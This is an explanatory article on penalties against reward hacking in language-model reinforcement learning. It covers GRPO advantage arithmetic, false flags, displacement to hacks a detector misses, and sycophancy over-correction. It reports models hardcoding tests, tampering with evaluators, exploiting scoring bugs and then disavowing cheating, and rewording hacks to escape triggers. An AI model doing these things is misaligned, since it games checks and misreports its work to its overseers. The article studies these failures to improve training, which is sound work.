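# Penalties against reward hacking and their side effects on legitimate behaviour

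## What is reward hacking, and what is a penalty against it?

Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model raises its score without doing the task. For example, a model that should repair a faulty program may instead rewrite the tests that grade the repair. One defence is a penalty that subtracts points whenever the shortcut appears, but legitimate work often resembles the shortcut. A careful answer may quote the question at length, and a hard problem may need a long solution, so a penalty on copying or length can lower the scores of outputs the developers wanted. How much the penalty affects those outputs depends on how training turns scores into changes in behaviour.

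### From prompt to update

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A *rollout* is one output drawn from the policy, or one whole attempt at a longer task with many actions. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt produces different rollouts, and training depends on those differences.

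When a rollout ends, it receives a single number as its reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which only the finished output is scored, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The update then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to raise the average reward of future rollouts.

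A reward of 1 means little on a prompt that the policy always gets right, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. The *advantage* of a rollout is how much better it scored than others for the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of two algorithms that dominate current practice according to Yang and colleagues, samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and calculates for each of them:

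advantage = the rollout's reward − the mean reward of its group

Some versions also divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If every rollout in the group scored the same, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. When a rollout gets a single score at the end, all its tokens share the same advantage, so the update does not single out the sentence or line of code that earned the score.

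### The score and the task

The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises. The *true reward* measures what the designers wanted, and it is often unavailable during training. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin give the everyday example of a student who learns to write what a professor with strong and sometimes wrong opinions wants to hear. The grade is the proxy reward. The university presumably cares about whether the student reasons well, but a flattering essay can get top marks while showing very little good reasoning.

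Programming is a clearer example, because anyone can run the result. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems in which a model can easily cheat. The model can hardcode the test cases, by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or it can edit the test files. Either way, the program may earn a perfect proxy reward and still fail on the first input that the tests did not include.

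Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward without doing the intended task, or at its expense. It predates language models. Yang and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded an agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) defines reward hacking by what the designers intended. This definition is right but awkward to enforce automatically, because a program can inspect only the output, not the intention behind the task.

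The shortcuts a policy finds depend on where its reward comes from. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a programmatic check, which compares the answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Such a check is exact, but only about what it covers. The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* uses a puzzle in which a model sees labelled examples and must state the rule behind them. The intended answer is a rule such as "plants with purple leaves are toxic". The shortcut is to list each plant as toxic or safe, which a naive checker accepts. Renaming the plants and checking again exposes the shortcut, because only a real rule still works. Models that can use tools can find more kinds of shortcut. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave them tasks in which they could skip verification steps, infer the answer from stray metadata, or tamper with the functions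 that evaluate them.

Conversation and advice have no answer key, so developers often train a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that its score at best correlates with real usefulness. When training optimises the score too hard, quality first improves and then declines, which is called over-optimisation. He illustrates this with an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one to train the policy and the other as an independent check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. The shortcuts here are whatever pleases the raters, or whatever the reward model wrongly predicts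 will please them. The best-known is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

Developers can also have a language model judge answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric. This is flexible and needs no separately trained reward model, but Yang and colleagues list verbosity bias and limited reliability on factually complex material among the weaknesses of such judges. A policy can therefore raise its score by padding its answers or by making plausible claims that the judge can't check.

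Training can instil habits that don't look like cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes how models learned during training to mention creatures. Developers then fine-tuned new models on those outputs, and several models ended up fixated on creatures.

### How often released models still do it

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code. When METR's staff asked, the same models disavowed cheating, so ignorance did not explain the behaviour.

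The most recent figures come from a public tracker that Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched in December 2026. The five models that reward hacked least, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, had rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. At the high end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% over 25 test scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself, but it is not disinterested, because it works for laboratories at both ends of the ranking. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among them, and notes that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

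The rate also depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for the same model on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the best result there. The benchmark's paper, *CheatBench* (2026), warns that a low score means only that the model didn't take the opportunities to cheat that the designers had planted. So 0.7% is the rate on one set of opportunities to cheat, and it doesn't measure how likely a model is to cheat on an arbitrary task.

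Telling a model not to cheat sometimes helps. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can limit reward hacking. But MIRI presents results in which a model hacked 80% of the time under the original prompt and just as often when the prompt included a plea not to cheat. When asked to use only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, the model hacked 95% of the time.

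There is also evidence that training makes the problem worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit the literal wording of a task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that more capable models did not attempt to cheat more often, which the institute's researchers take as a sign that training methods matter a good deal. If they are right, training is a sensible place to intervene.

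### What a penalty changes

A penalty alters the reward and leaves the rest of the procedure alone. Write x for the prompt, y for the rollout and R for the original reward. The general form is:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · T(x, y)

The *trigger*, T, equals 1 when the rollout meets the condition that sets off the penalty and 0 otherwise. The weight λ (lambda) is the amount a flagged rollout loses.

Suppose GRPO, in the version that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, samples four rollouts for one programming prompt. One solves the problem, one hardcodes the tests, and two are legitimate attempts that fail. The first two pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0. If the trigger fires only on the hardcoded program, the advantages are as follows.

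| Rollout | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +0.5 | +0.75 | +1 |
| Hardcoded tests | +0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Honest failure | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Honest failure | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

Without a penalty, training reinforces the cheat as strongly as the solution. A penalty weight of 1 makes the reward for cheating equal to the reward for honest failure, and only a larger weight makes it lower. The penalty also changes the advantages of the three unpenalized rollouts, because it lowers the mean reward used to compute all four advantages.

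Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect of the penalty weight λ harder to control. If all four rollouts in a group pass and the trigger fires on one, the flagged rollout's distance from the mean and the standard deviation are both proportional to λ, so λ cancels. The flagged rollout gets an advantage of about −1.7 and the others get about +0.6, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. A developer who cautiously chooses a small weight therefore doesn't reduce the penalty's effect in such a group.

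Penalties differ mainly in their triggers. Some triggers fire when an answer repeats too much of the prompt. Others depend on surface form, such as length, repeated phrases or a missing format. These surface-form triggers are often graded, with a larger penalty for a longer overrun, so T takes values other than 0 and 1.

A third family relies on a *detector*, a program or model that decides whether a rollout is a reward hack. Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting hacks in code: extra tests hidden from the model, a language model as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Penalties are most likely to be misapplied in ambiguous cases. Finally, the *KL penalty* grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference copy of the original model. It does not target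 any particular shortcut.

Each of these conditions is an observable stand-in for reward hacking, so R′ is still a proxy reward. Yang and colleagues argue that every term added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit. The trigger can also fire on a legitimate rollout. This is a *false flag*, and the rollout loses the same λ as a real hack. For example, the honest solution in the table would have lost λ if the trigger had fired on it.

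Developers can also use other methods, alone or with a penalty. They can repair the environment so that it no longer rewards the shortcut. The US standards agency NIST means this when it says that developers must design training tasks carefully. They can use inoculation prompting, in which they ask for the hack during training and drop the request afterwards, in the hope that the model will associate hacking with the request. Or they can use *screening*, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. A false flag then wastes a good rollout, whereas a penalty would teach the policy to produce fewer like it.

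## Why does a penalty also hit legitimate behaviour?

Ideally, a developer would change the reward so that training removes the shortcut and leaves all other behaviour alone. Reinforcement learning theory has long described reward changes that are guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but these are useless against shortcuts because a penalty deters a behaviour only by changing which behaviour earns the most. Whether legitimate work survives that change depends mostly on how often the penalty is applied by mistake and how hard the task is.

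### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

Researchers often add small rewards along the way to a goal so that an agent doesn't have to wait a long time for feedback. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong, as it did in the boat race. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one kind of shaping never changes which policy is best.

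Their method gives every state a number, its potential Φ. In language-model training, a state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. Each new token moves the model from a state z to a state z′ and earns an extra reward:

F(z, z′) = γ · Φ(z′) − Φ(z)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Yang and colleagues note that nearly all training frameworks for language models set it to 1. With γ at 1, an agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount for moving back, so it gains nothing by going in circles.

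Now add up the extra rewards over a whole answer of T tokens, from the prompt z₀ to the end z_T:

[Φ(z₁) − Φ(z₀)] + [Φ(z₂) − Φ(z₁)] + … + [Φ(z_T) − Φ(z_T₋₁)] = Φ(z_T) − Φ(z₀)

When the shaping rewards are added up over an episode, all the intermediate potentials cancel. The theorem treats every episode as ending in the same state, whose potential is zero by convention. The total is therefore −Φ(z₀), which depends only on the prompt. An honest solution and a program that hardcodes the test answers get the same constant, and GRPO removes it anyway when it subtracts the group's mean. If different answers could end with different potentials, the total could be any score, including a penalty on hacks, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold.

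Some algorithms keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for these algorithms, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting from different estimates. This may speed up learning, but a hack that earned the most before shaping still earns the most afterwards.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any added reward other than potential-based shaping may lead to a worse policy, unless one knows more about the task. A penalty on reward hacking is not potential-based shaping, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will leave legitimate behaviour intact.

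That does not prove that a penalty does harm. Suppose an honest solution and a hack both earn the maximum reward of 1, and the trigger fires on every hack and on nothing else. After the penalty, only the honest solution is optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the 1999 result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. Any such change would also preserve a hack that is among the best policies. A developer who wants to deter that hack therefore has to give up the guarantee that the best policies are preserved, and rely on the accuracy of the trigger.

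### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that honest work on a task succeeds with probability s and earns 1 when it does, while a hack always earns 1. The trigger fires on a hack with probability q. It fires on honest work with probability f, whether or not the work succeeds. Each time it fires, the rollout loses P, which plays the role of λ in the general formula. The average rewards are:

honest work: s − f · P

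hack: 1 − q · P

Hacking stops paying when the first average exceeds the second, which means (q − f) · P > 1 − s. As long as the trigger fires more often on hacks than on honest work, this gives:

P > (1 − s) / (q − f)

The numerator is the hack's advantage over honest work, which grows as the task gets harder. The denominator measures how well the trigger distinguishes the hack from honest work. If q is no larger than f, no penalty makes honest work the better option.

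The numbers in the following examples are invented. Take a hard task with s = 0.2 and a fairly accurate trigger with q = 0.9 and f = 0.05. Honest work earns more on average than hacking once P exceeds 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94, and at that penalty it still averages about 0.15. With a smaller penalty, hacking earns more, and the penalty in at least one real training run was too small.

With a poorer trigger, q = 0.7 and f = 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.8/0.4 = 2. At a penalty of 2, honest work averages 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and so does the hack. An empty answer or a refusal scores higher than both, at 0, provided the trigger doesn't fire on it. A penalty above 2 makes honest work score higher than hacking, but it pushes both averages further below zero.

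Honest work beats refusal only while s − f · P is positive, that is, while P is less than s/f. The developer therefore needs a penalty above the first bound and below the second. Such a penalty exists when (1 − s)/(q − f) is less than s/f, and this simplifies to:

f < s · q

So the false-flag rate has to be lower than the success rate multiplied by the detection rate. If the policy solves a problem once in twenty attempts, even a trigger that catches every hack must misfire on fewer than one honest attempt in twenty. The condition is easiest to fail on the hardest problems, as the more accurate trigger (q = 0.9, f = 0.05) illustrates:

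| Chance that honest work succeeds | Hacking stops paying above | Refusal beats honest work above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | 1 |

A developer who sets P = 1.5 for all three tasks gets the behaviour they wanted on the first two. On the third, honest attempts average a reward of −0.025 and hacks average −0.35, so giving up earns the highest reward.

### Refusal and displacement

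A policy learns from sampled rollouts rather than by calculating these averages, so training reinforces refusal only if some rollouts refuse and score above their group's mean. A policy that almost never refuses may therefore keep attempting tasks for a long time. Once refusals appear and outscore the attempts in their group, each update makes them more common. Researchers who penalised copying measured a rise in refusals.

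The developer can also subtract reward for refusing. But the model should refuse some prompts, and it cannot know the answers to some questions. A penalty on refusals needs its own way to detect them, which will wrongly penalise refusals in these cases.

Besides refusing, a policy can respond to a penalty by switching from the penalised shortcut to another one, which is called displacement. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the policy has a second hack on which the trigger fires only 10% of the time. With s = 0.2, the more accurate trigger and a penalty of 2, the first hack averages −0.8, honest work averages 0.1, and the second hack averages 0.8. The penalty deters the first hack, but training now favours the second. To deter that one too, P would have to exceed 0.8/(0.1 − 0.05) = 16, which is four times the level above which refusal scores higher than honest work.

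The second hack can simply be a rewording of the first that the trigger misses. When the model samples many versions of a hack, training reinforces those that escape the penalty, so the detection rate q tends to fall during training. A q measured before training is therefore likely to be too high for the formula.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, encountered a mild form of displacement while training models with GRPO to resist sycophancy. They rewarded the model for following the evidence it was given when a user insisted on an opinion. They saw that a vague answer could score moderately well on most parts of this reward, because it neither gave in to the user nor contradicted the evidence, so they added a penalty on hedging and on agreement with the user's opinion. When they trained without a minimum length, the policy converged on short, hedging answers,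 with a mean length below 60 tokens by step 400.

Once a policy has collapsed into hedging, it is hard for the policy to recover, because a group of hedging answers that all earn the same reward gives it nothing to learn from. Mohsin and colleagues prevented this collapse by first fine-tuning the model on answers grounded in the evidence and using a fairly strong KL penalty.

A prompt can make a model retreat into vagueness without any further training. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added an instruction against sycophancy to prompts in which the user stated a false belief. In several settings, the instruction reduced the rate at which models switched from a correct answer to the user's error, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning turned off, DeepSeek and Doubao also switched from correct answers to expressions of uncertainty,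 at rates of 21.8% and 20.9%. This shift was larger than the reduction in sycophantic errors, though an uncertain answer misleads the user less than a false one.

### False flags when hacking is rare

The threshold holds q and f fixed, but the mix of rollouts they apply to changes during training. In an example with 1,000 rollouts, the same illustrative trigger as before catches 90% of hacks and misfires on 5% of honest work.

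| | Half of the rollouts are hacks | 2% of the rollouts are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Honest rollouts flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are false | 5% | 73% |

If the first column describes the start of training and the second a later stage, the penalty has worked very well, and the number of flags has fallen from 475 to 67. But a developer who watches only that number would miss that nearly three quarters of the remaining penalties fall on honest work. As a penalty reduces hacking, the share of its flags that are false grows. That share would be even higher if the trigger missed most of the remaining hacks.

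The trigger still fires on an honest rollout 5% of the time, so an honest rollout is no more likely to lose reward than it was at the start. But the penalty's effect on training shifts from mostly pushing the policy away from hacking to mostly pushing it away from whatever the 49 honest rollouts have in common, such as a long quotation or a table of constants.

Removing the penalty once hacks are rare doesn't solve the problem, because a hack would again earn a reward of 1 while honest work on a hard task would not. Reducing the penalty is safer in principle if it stays above the threshold, but it doesn't help in groups where dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ.

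### What one false flag does to a group

The damage from a false flag depends on the other rollouts in its group. For example, a group of four honest attempts, two correct and two wrong, might earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If each advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, with no division by the standard deviation, the correct answers get +0.5 and the wrong ones get −0.5. If the penalty is then triggered by mistake on one correct answer and subtracts 1, the rewards become 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The flagged answer's advantage falls from +0.5 to −0.25, while the wrong answers' advantages rise from −0.5 to −0.25 and the other correct answer's rises from +0.5 to +0.75.

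The update now treats the flagged answer as a third wrong one, and the two answers that really are wrong lose probability only half as strongly as before. In the version Mohsin and colleagues used, which divides by the standard deviation, the flagged answer would drop from +1 to about −0.58, and the wrong answers would rise from −1 to the same value.

The penalty does more harm when the flagged answer is the only correct one in its group. A penalty of 1 then makes all four rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from its one success. A penalty of 2 gives the correct answer an advantage of −0.75 and each wrong answer +0.25, so training reinforces the failures. Groups with a single success are common on hard problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, about 41% of groups of four contain exactly one correct answer.

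A single quoted sentence may have set off the trigger, but the update makes the correct reasoning less probable too. Over many groups, the reasoning regains some probability because it also appears in correct answers without the quotation, but the feature that set off the trigger does not recover this way. False flags therefore do more lasting damage to legitimate habits that resemble the shortcut than to general ability.

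Comparing answers within a group also limits what a well-aimed penalty can achieve. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) conjectures that, under GRPO, an honest answer has to get a higher reward than the sycophantic answers in its group. If all the sampled answers are equally sycophantic, a penalty lowers every reward by the same amount and the advantages don't change.

### The same act can be a shortcut or good work

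False flags are likely to cluster in practice, because legitimate work sometimes consists of the act that the trigger is meant to detect. The single value of f used so far treats false flags as if they occurred at random.

A program that looks up its outputs in a table is a good solution if the developer asked for the number of days in each month, but it is a hack if the table's entries are the test cases. The two programs can look the same, and the difference is where the entries come from. Likewise, an answer that repeats half the prompt may be padding, or it may be quoting the contract clause that the user asked about.

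Agreement is the hardest case, because whether it is sycophantic may depend only on whether the user is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 6. If the model answers 6, the paper labels the reply genuine agreement. If the user believed the answer was 5 and the model said 5, it would be echoing the user in the same way, but the reply would be sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues on similar grounds that an evaluation shouldn't treat agreement itself as the fault. It proposes three conditions for sycophancy: a cue from the user, a shift towards the user's position, and a resulting loss of quality. A penalty triggered by the shift alone will also hit a model that has just accepted a valid correction.

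An average false-flag rate can hide prompts on which the trigger always flags honest work. A trigger with an average f of 0.05 might misfire on one honest rollout in twenty for every prompt. Or it might misfire on every honest rollout for 5% of prompts, where the right answer is a lookup table or a quotation, and never on the rest. For that 5% of prompts, f is 1 and q − f is negative, so no penalty can make honest work score higher than the hack, and a larger penalty only increases the hack's advantage. A developer who tests the trigger on a mixed sample would get the same 5% in both cases.

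### When models stop agreeing with users who are right

There is good reason to act against sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) sampled agreeing and correcting replies to users who held false beliefs, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several replies to those prompts, sycophancy increased with the number of replies they chose from.

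Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a simple penalty. They trained a small classifier on a reward model's internal activations to score sycophancy, then subtracted λ times that score from the reward. They had a language model write up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems and kept the one with the highest reward. They then measured how much more favourable the feedback became when the user claimed to like the poem rather than dislike it. Selecting by the original reward widened this gap, while selecting by the penalised reward narrowed it. But feedback on a poem can't be checked against a correct answer, so the result doesn't show whether the same penalty would make a model disagree with users who are right.

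Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that spares those users by design. It subtracts reward for agreement only on prompts where the user's belief is false:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y) · 1[the belief in x is false]

Here A is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and the last factor is 1 for false beliefs and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with the right λ for each prompt, this correction gives the policy closest to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that endorse false beliefs no more often than the original model. But someone has to know during training which beliefs are false, and a developer who knows that is close to having an answer key. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training. They also warn that real agreement detectors are noisy, since neutrality and soft endorsement are hard to tell apart,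 and that training may exploit the detector's errors.

The agreement penalty that Mohsin and colleagues used in actual GRPO training has no such exemption. It applies whenever the answer supports the user's stated opinion, even when the evidence supports that opinion too. The right answer is then penalised, and the parts of the reward that favour following the evidence have to outweigh the penalty. They seem to have done so overall, since faithfulness to the evidence on factual questions rose in all five trained models. However, that measure averages cases where the evidence favours the user with cases where it doesn't, so a large gain in the second group could hide a loss in the first.

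The clearest evidence of over-correction comes from methods that counter sycophancy without subtracting a penalty. Like penalties, they discourage agreeing with the user, which is sometimes right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, had a simulated user tentatively suggest the correct answer, and counted how often the models accepted it. The table compares those rates with accuracy on prompts containing misleading information, with ranges over three models.

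| Method | Accepted a correct suggestion | Correct despite misleading information |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 60.9–75.2% | 4.2–9.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with false claims | 27.4–46.7% | 20.1–23.8% |
| GRPO | 35.9–50.2% | 28.0–37.0% |
| Reward for each informative reasoning step | 64.8–79.6% | 42.6–50.3% |

Fine-tuned models rejected more than half of the correct suggestions. The comparison has no untreated model, so the exact drop in acceptance is unknown. The step-by-step prompt is the closest substitute, and with it the model accepted almost any suggestion. The last row is the paper's own method, which rewards reasoning steps that reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. It did well on both measures, which suggests that over-correction isn't inevitable when the reward depends more on whether the answer is correct than on whether the model agrees.

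In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the preferred answers, the model kept to a correct position when a user objected without giving evidence. Across four models and four datasets, this training reduced unjustified caving in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when it received valid evidence.

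Some of these losses were small, but others were larger than the gain. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of caving in fell by 33 points, but its rate of justified correction fell by about 50. On mathematical problems, Ma and colleagues presented the same correct explanation either as a reference note or as the user's own opinion. Training reduced correction by 18 points when the explanation was presented as a reference note and by 53 points when it was presented as the user's opinion. The model had apparently learned to discount the user's arguments regardless of their quality.

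The trade-off wasn't universal, as the same model improved in both respects on questions about little-known people and things. Training on both goals together also helped, but 7 of the 16 combinations still failed to improve on both. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive justified and unjustified changes of mind, which may be why it is hard to suppress one without the other.

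Experiments with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it writes and involves no training, suggest the same. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B away from agreement and tested it on both sides of each topic. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14% from a similar starting level. A test that presented only false claims would have missed this second drop.

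Anthropic has described over-correction in its 2025 model Claude Haiku 4.5. It reports that it trained the model with an emphasis on pushback, which in testing could feel excessive to the user, and that it reduced this tendency in Claude Opus 4.5. On a test in which models took over old conversations, some of which had already turned sycophantic, Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to its decision to reduce pushback.

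The cost of making a model stubborn depends on how often it is wrong in the first place. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then objected to every answer without giving a reason. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, k the rate at which the model abandoned right answers, and c the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. The objection changes accuracy by:

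Δ = (1 − a) · c − a · k

When Qwen3-4B had up to 1,024 tokens to reply to an objection, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. It had started with 66% correct, so the objection raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. A penalty that stopped the model from ever changing its answer would have prevented that gain.

Lee also tried to suppress caving to pressure by steering. When Qwen3-4B had no room to reason before answering, steering reduced the rate of caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced self-correction from 13.8% to 1.5% and did not change accuracy. The two behaviours were less tightly linked when the model could reason first. With short replies, a classifier trained to predict which wrong answers the model would correct also helped to predict which right answers it would abandon. With full replies, the classifier did not help to predict which right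 answers the model would abandon. Lee concludes that part of the apparent conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes from testing models that can't finish their reasoning.

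## How is copying from the prompt penalised?

Copying is one of the easier shortcuts to detect, because a program can search the output for pieces of the prompt. Deciding whether the copying was legitimate is harder, because some tasks require it. A summary has to keep the names in the article, and a model asked to simplify a sentence should copy it if it is already simple. The published penalties on copying differ mostly in which copies they exempt. Most of the papers include no comparison with the same model trained without the penalty, so their results rarely show whether it helped.

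### Why copying can raise the score

When a task has no single right answer, researchers often score an output by the words it shares with an answer that a person wrote. ROUGE-1, a common score of this kind, counts single words. In its balanced form it is:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference answer)

Suppose the task is to write a sentence using all three words in the prompt, "man, throw, frisbee", and the reference answer is "a man is throwing a frisbee". An output that just repeats the three words shares two of them with the reference and scores 4/9, or 0.44. "The man likes to throw his frisbee to the dog" is a proper sentence that uses all three words. It also shares two words with the reference, but scores only 4/16, or 0.25, because it is longer.

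In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) found this problem on CommonGen, a set of tasks of this type. When they trained the language model T5 on several word-overlap scores, the policy learned to repeat the words in the prompt.

Scores for text simplification can also reward copying. SARI, for example, compares the words an output added, deleted and kept with a human editor's choices, so an output that repeats the source unchanged still gets credit for the words the editor kept. Tests of factual support can favour copying too. If a judge checks only whether the source supports each statement, a sentence copied from the source will pass, whereas a paraphrase may introduce an error.

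A programming prompt may include a slow but correct reference kernel (a program that runs on a graphics processor) for the model to speed up. A model that returns the reference kernel unchanged passes every correctness test. If correctness earns some reward by itself, this copy scores higher than an ambitious rewrite that fails. A developer could forbid the model to return or call the reference code, but a broad ban would also exclude good solutions. A good solution might speed up the slow step and leave the rest unchanged, or call the same library routine as the reference for a step that the routine already does well.

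Models also copy when nothing in the reward pays for it directly. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. The problems were long arithmetic puzzles in which the few facts that matter are scattered among many that don't. To measure copying, they used n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens:

Overlap(y, x) = n-grams in the reasoning y that also occur in the prompt x / all n-grams in y

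With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the share of 3-grams in a model's reasoning that also appeared in the prompt ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. This share rose with prompt length in all seven models tested. At 64,000 tokens, more than half of the 10-grams in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning also appeared in the prompt, and a ten-token match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55–64% of the 64,000-token problems correctly when its 10-gram overlap was below 0.4. Above that level, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while its reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. This is a correlation, and a model may copy more because it is already failing to solve the problem. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern among problems that needed similar numbers of steps, which makes difficulty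 a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

They also found that correct reasoning copied more of the relevant facts and less of the irrelevant text. This suggests that a penalty on all copying would be misdirected, because it would also discourage copying relevant facts.

### When the task requires the prompt's words

For CommonGen, Ramamurthy and colleagues penalised copying by subtracting 1 from the reward if n-grams of the prompt also appeared in the output. ROUGE scores lie between 0 and 1, so under a ROUGE reward a flagged output could never end up above zero, however good it was.

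Penalising copying is difficult here because the task itself requires the model to use words from the prompt. Ramamurthy and colleagues describe the trigger only as n-gram overlap, without giving the length n. If n is 1, nearly every acceptable sentence sets off the trigger. Even the word "a" would do so, since the prompt begins with "generate a sentence with:". The false-flag rate f is then close to 1, and no penalty can make honest work score higher than the hack.

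If n is 2, the penalty applies to "man throw frisbee" but not to the sentence about the dog, where other words separate the three concepts. But a policy could avoid the penalty by listing the words backwards, because "frisbee throw man" shares no two-word sequence with the prompt.

Ramamurthy and colleagues report that policies trained from the original T5 model still hacked the reward despite the penalty. They then started from a model fine-tuned on example sentences. This model did not fall into repeating the prompt's words, so they dropped the penalty for those runs.

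Their test results include coverage, the share of required words that appear in the output:

| Training | Runs | Coverage of required words |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with the penalty | 12 settings | 49.2–88.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | – | 94.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning without the penalty | 12 settings | 96.0–97.7% |

The twelve settings combine two training algorithms with six reward functions. In all twelve, the model trained with the penalty used fewer of the required words than it had before any training. This drop is consistent with the penalty discouraging legitimate copying, but the second and fourth rows differ in their starting model as well as in the penalty, and Ramamurthy and colleagues report no run from the original T5 without the penalty. The reward function clearly mattered too, since coverage varied widely under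 the same penalty. The results support fine-tuning on examples first, but the effect of the penalty remains unknown.

### Penalising only an exact copy

A much narrower trigger appears in Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*. They trained a model with GRPO to rewrite sentences in simpler language, using this reward:

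R = max(0, SARI/100 − P_copy) × P_len

P_copy is 0.5 if the output is identical to the source sentence but the human simplification is not, and 0 otherwise. The factor P_len reduces the reward for outputs that are much longer than the human simplification.

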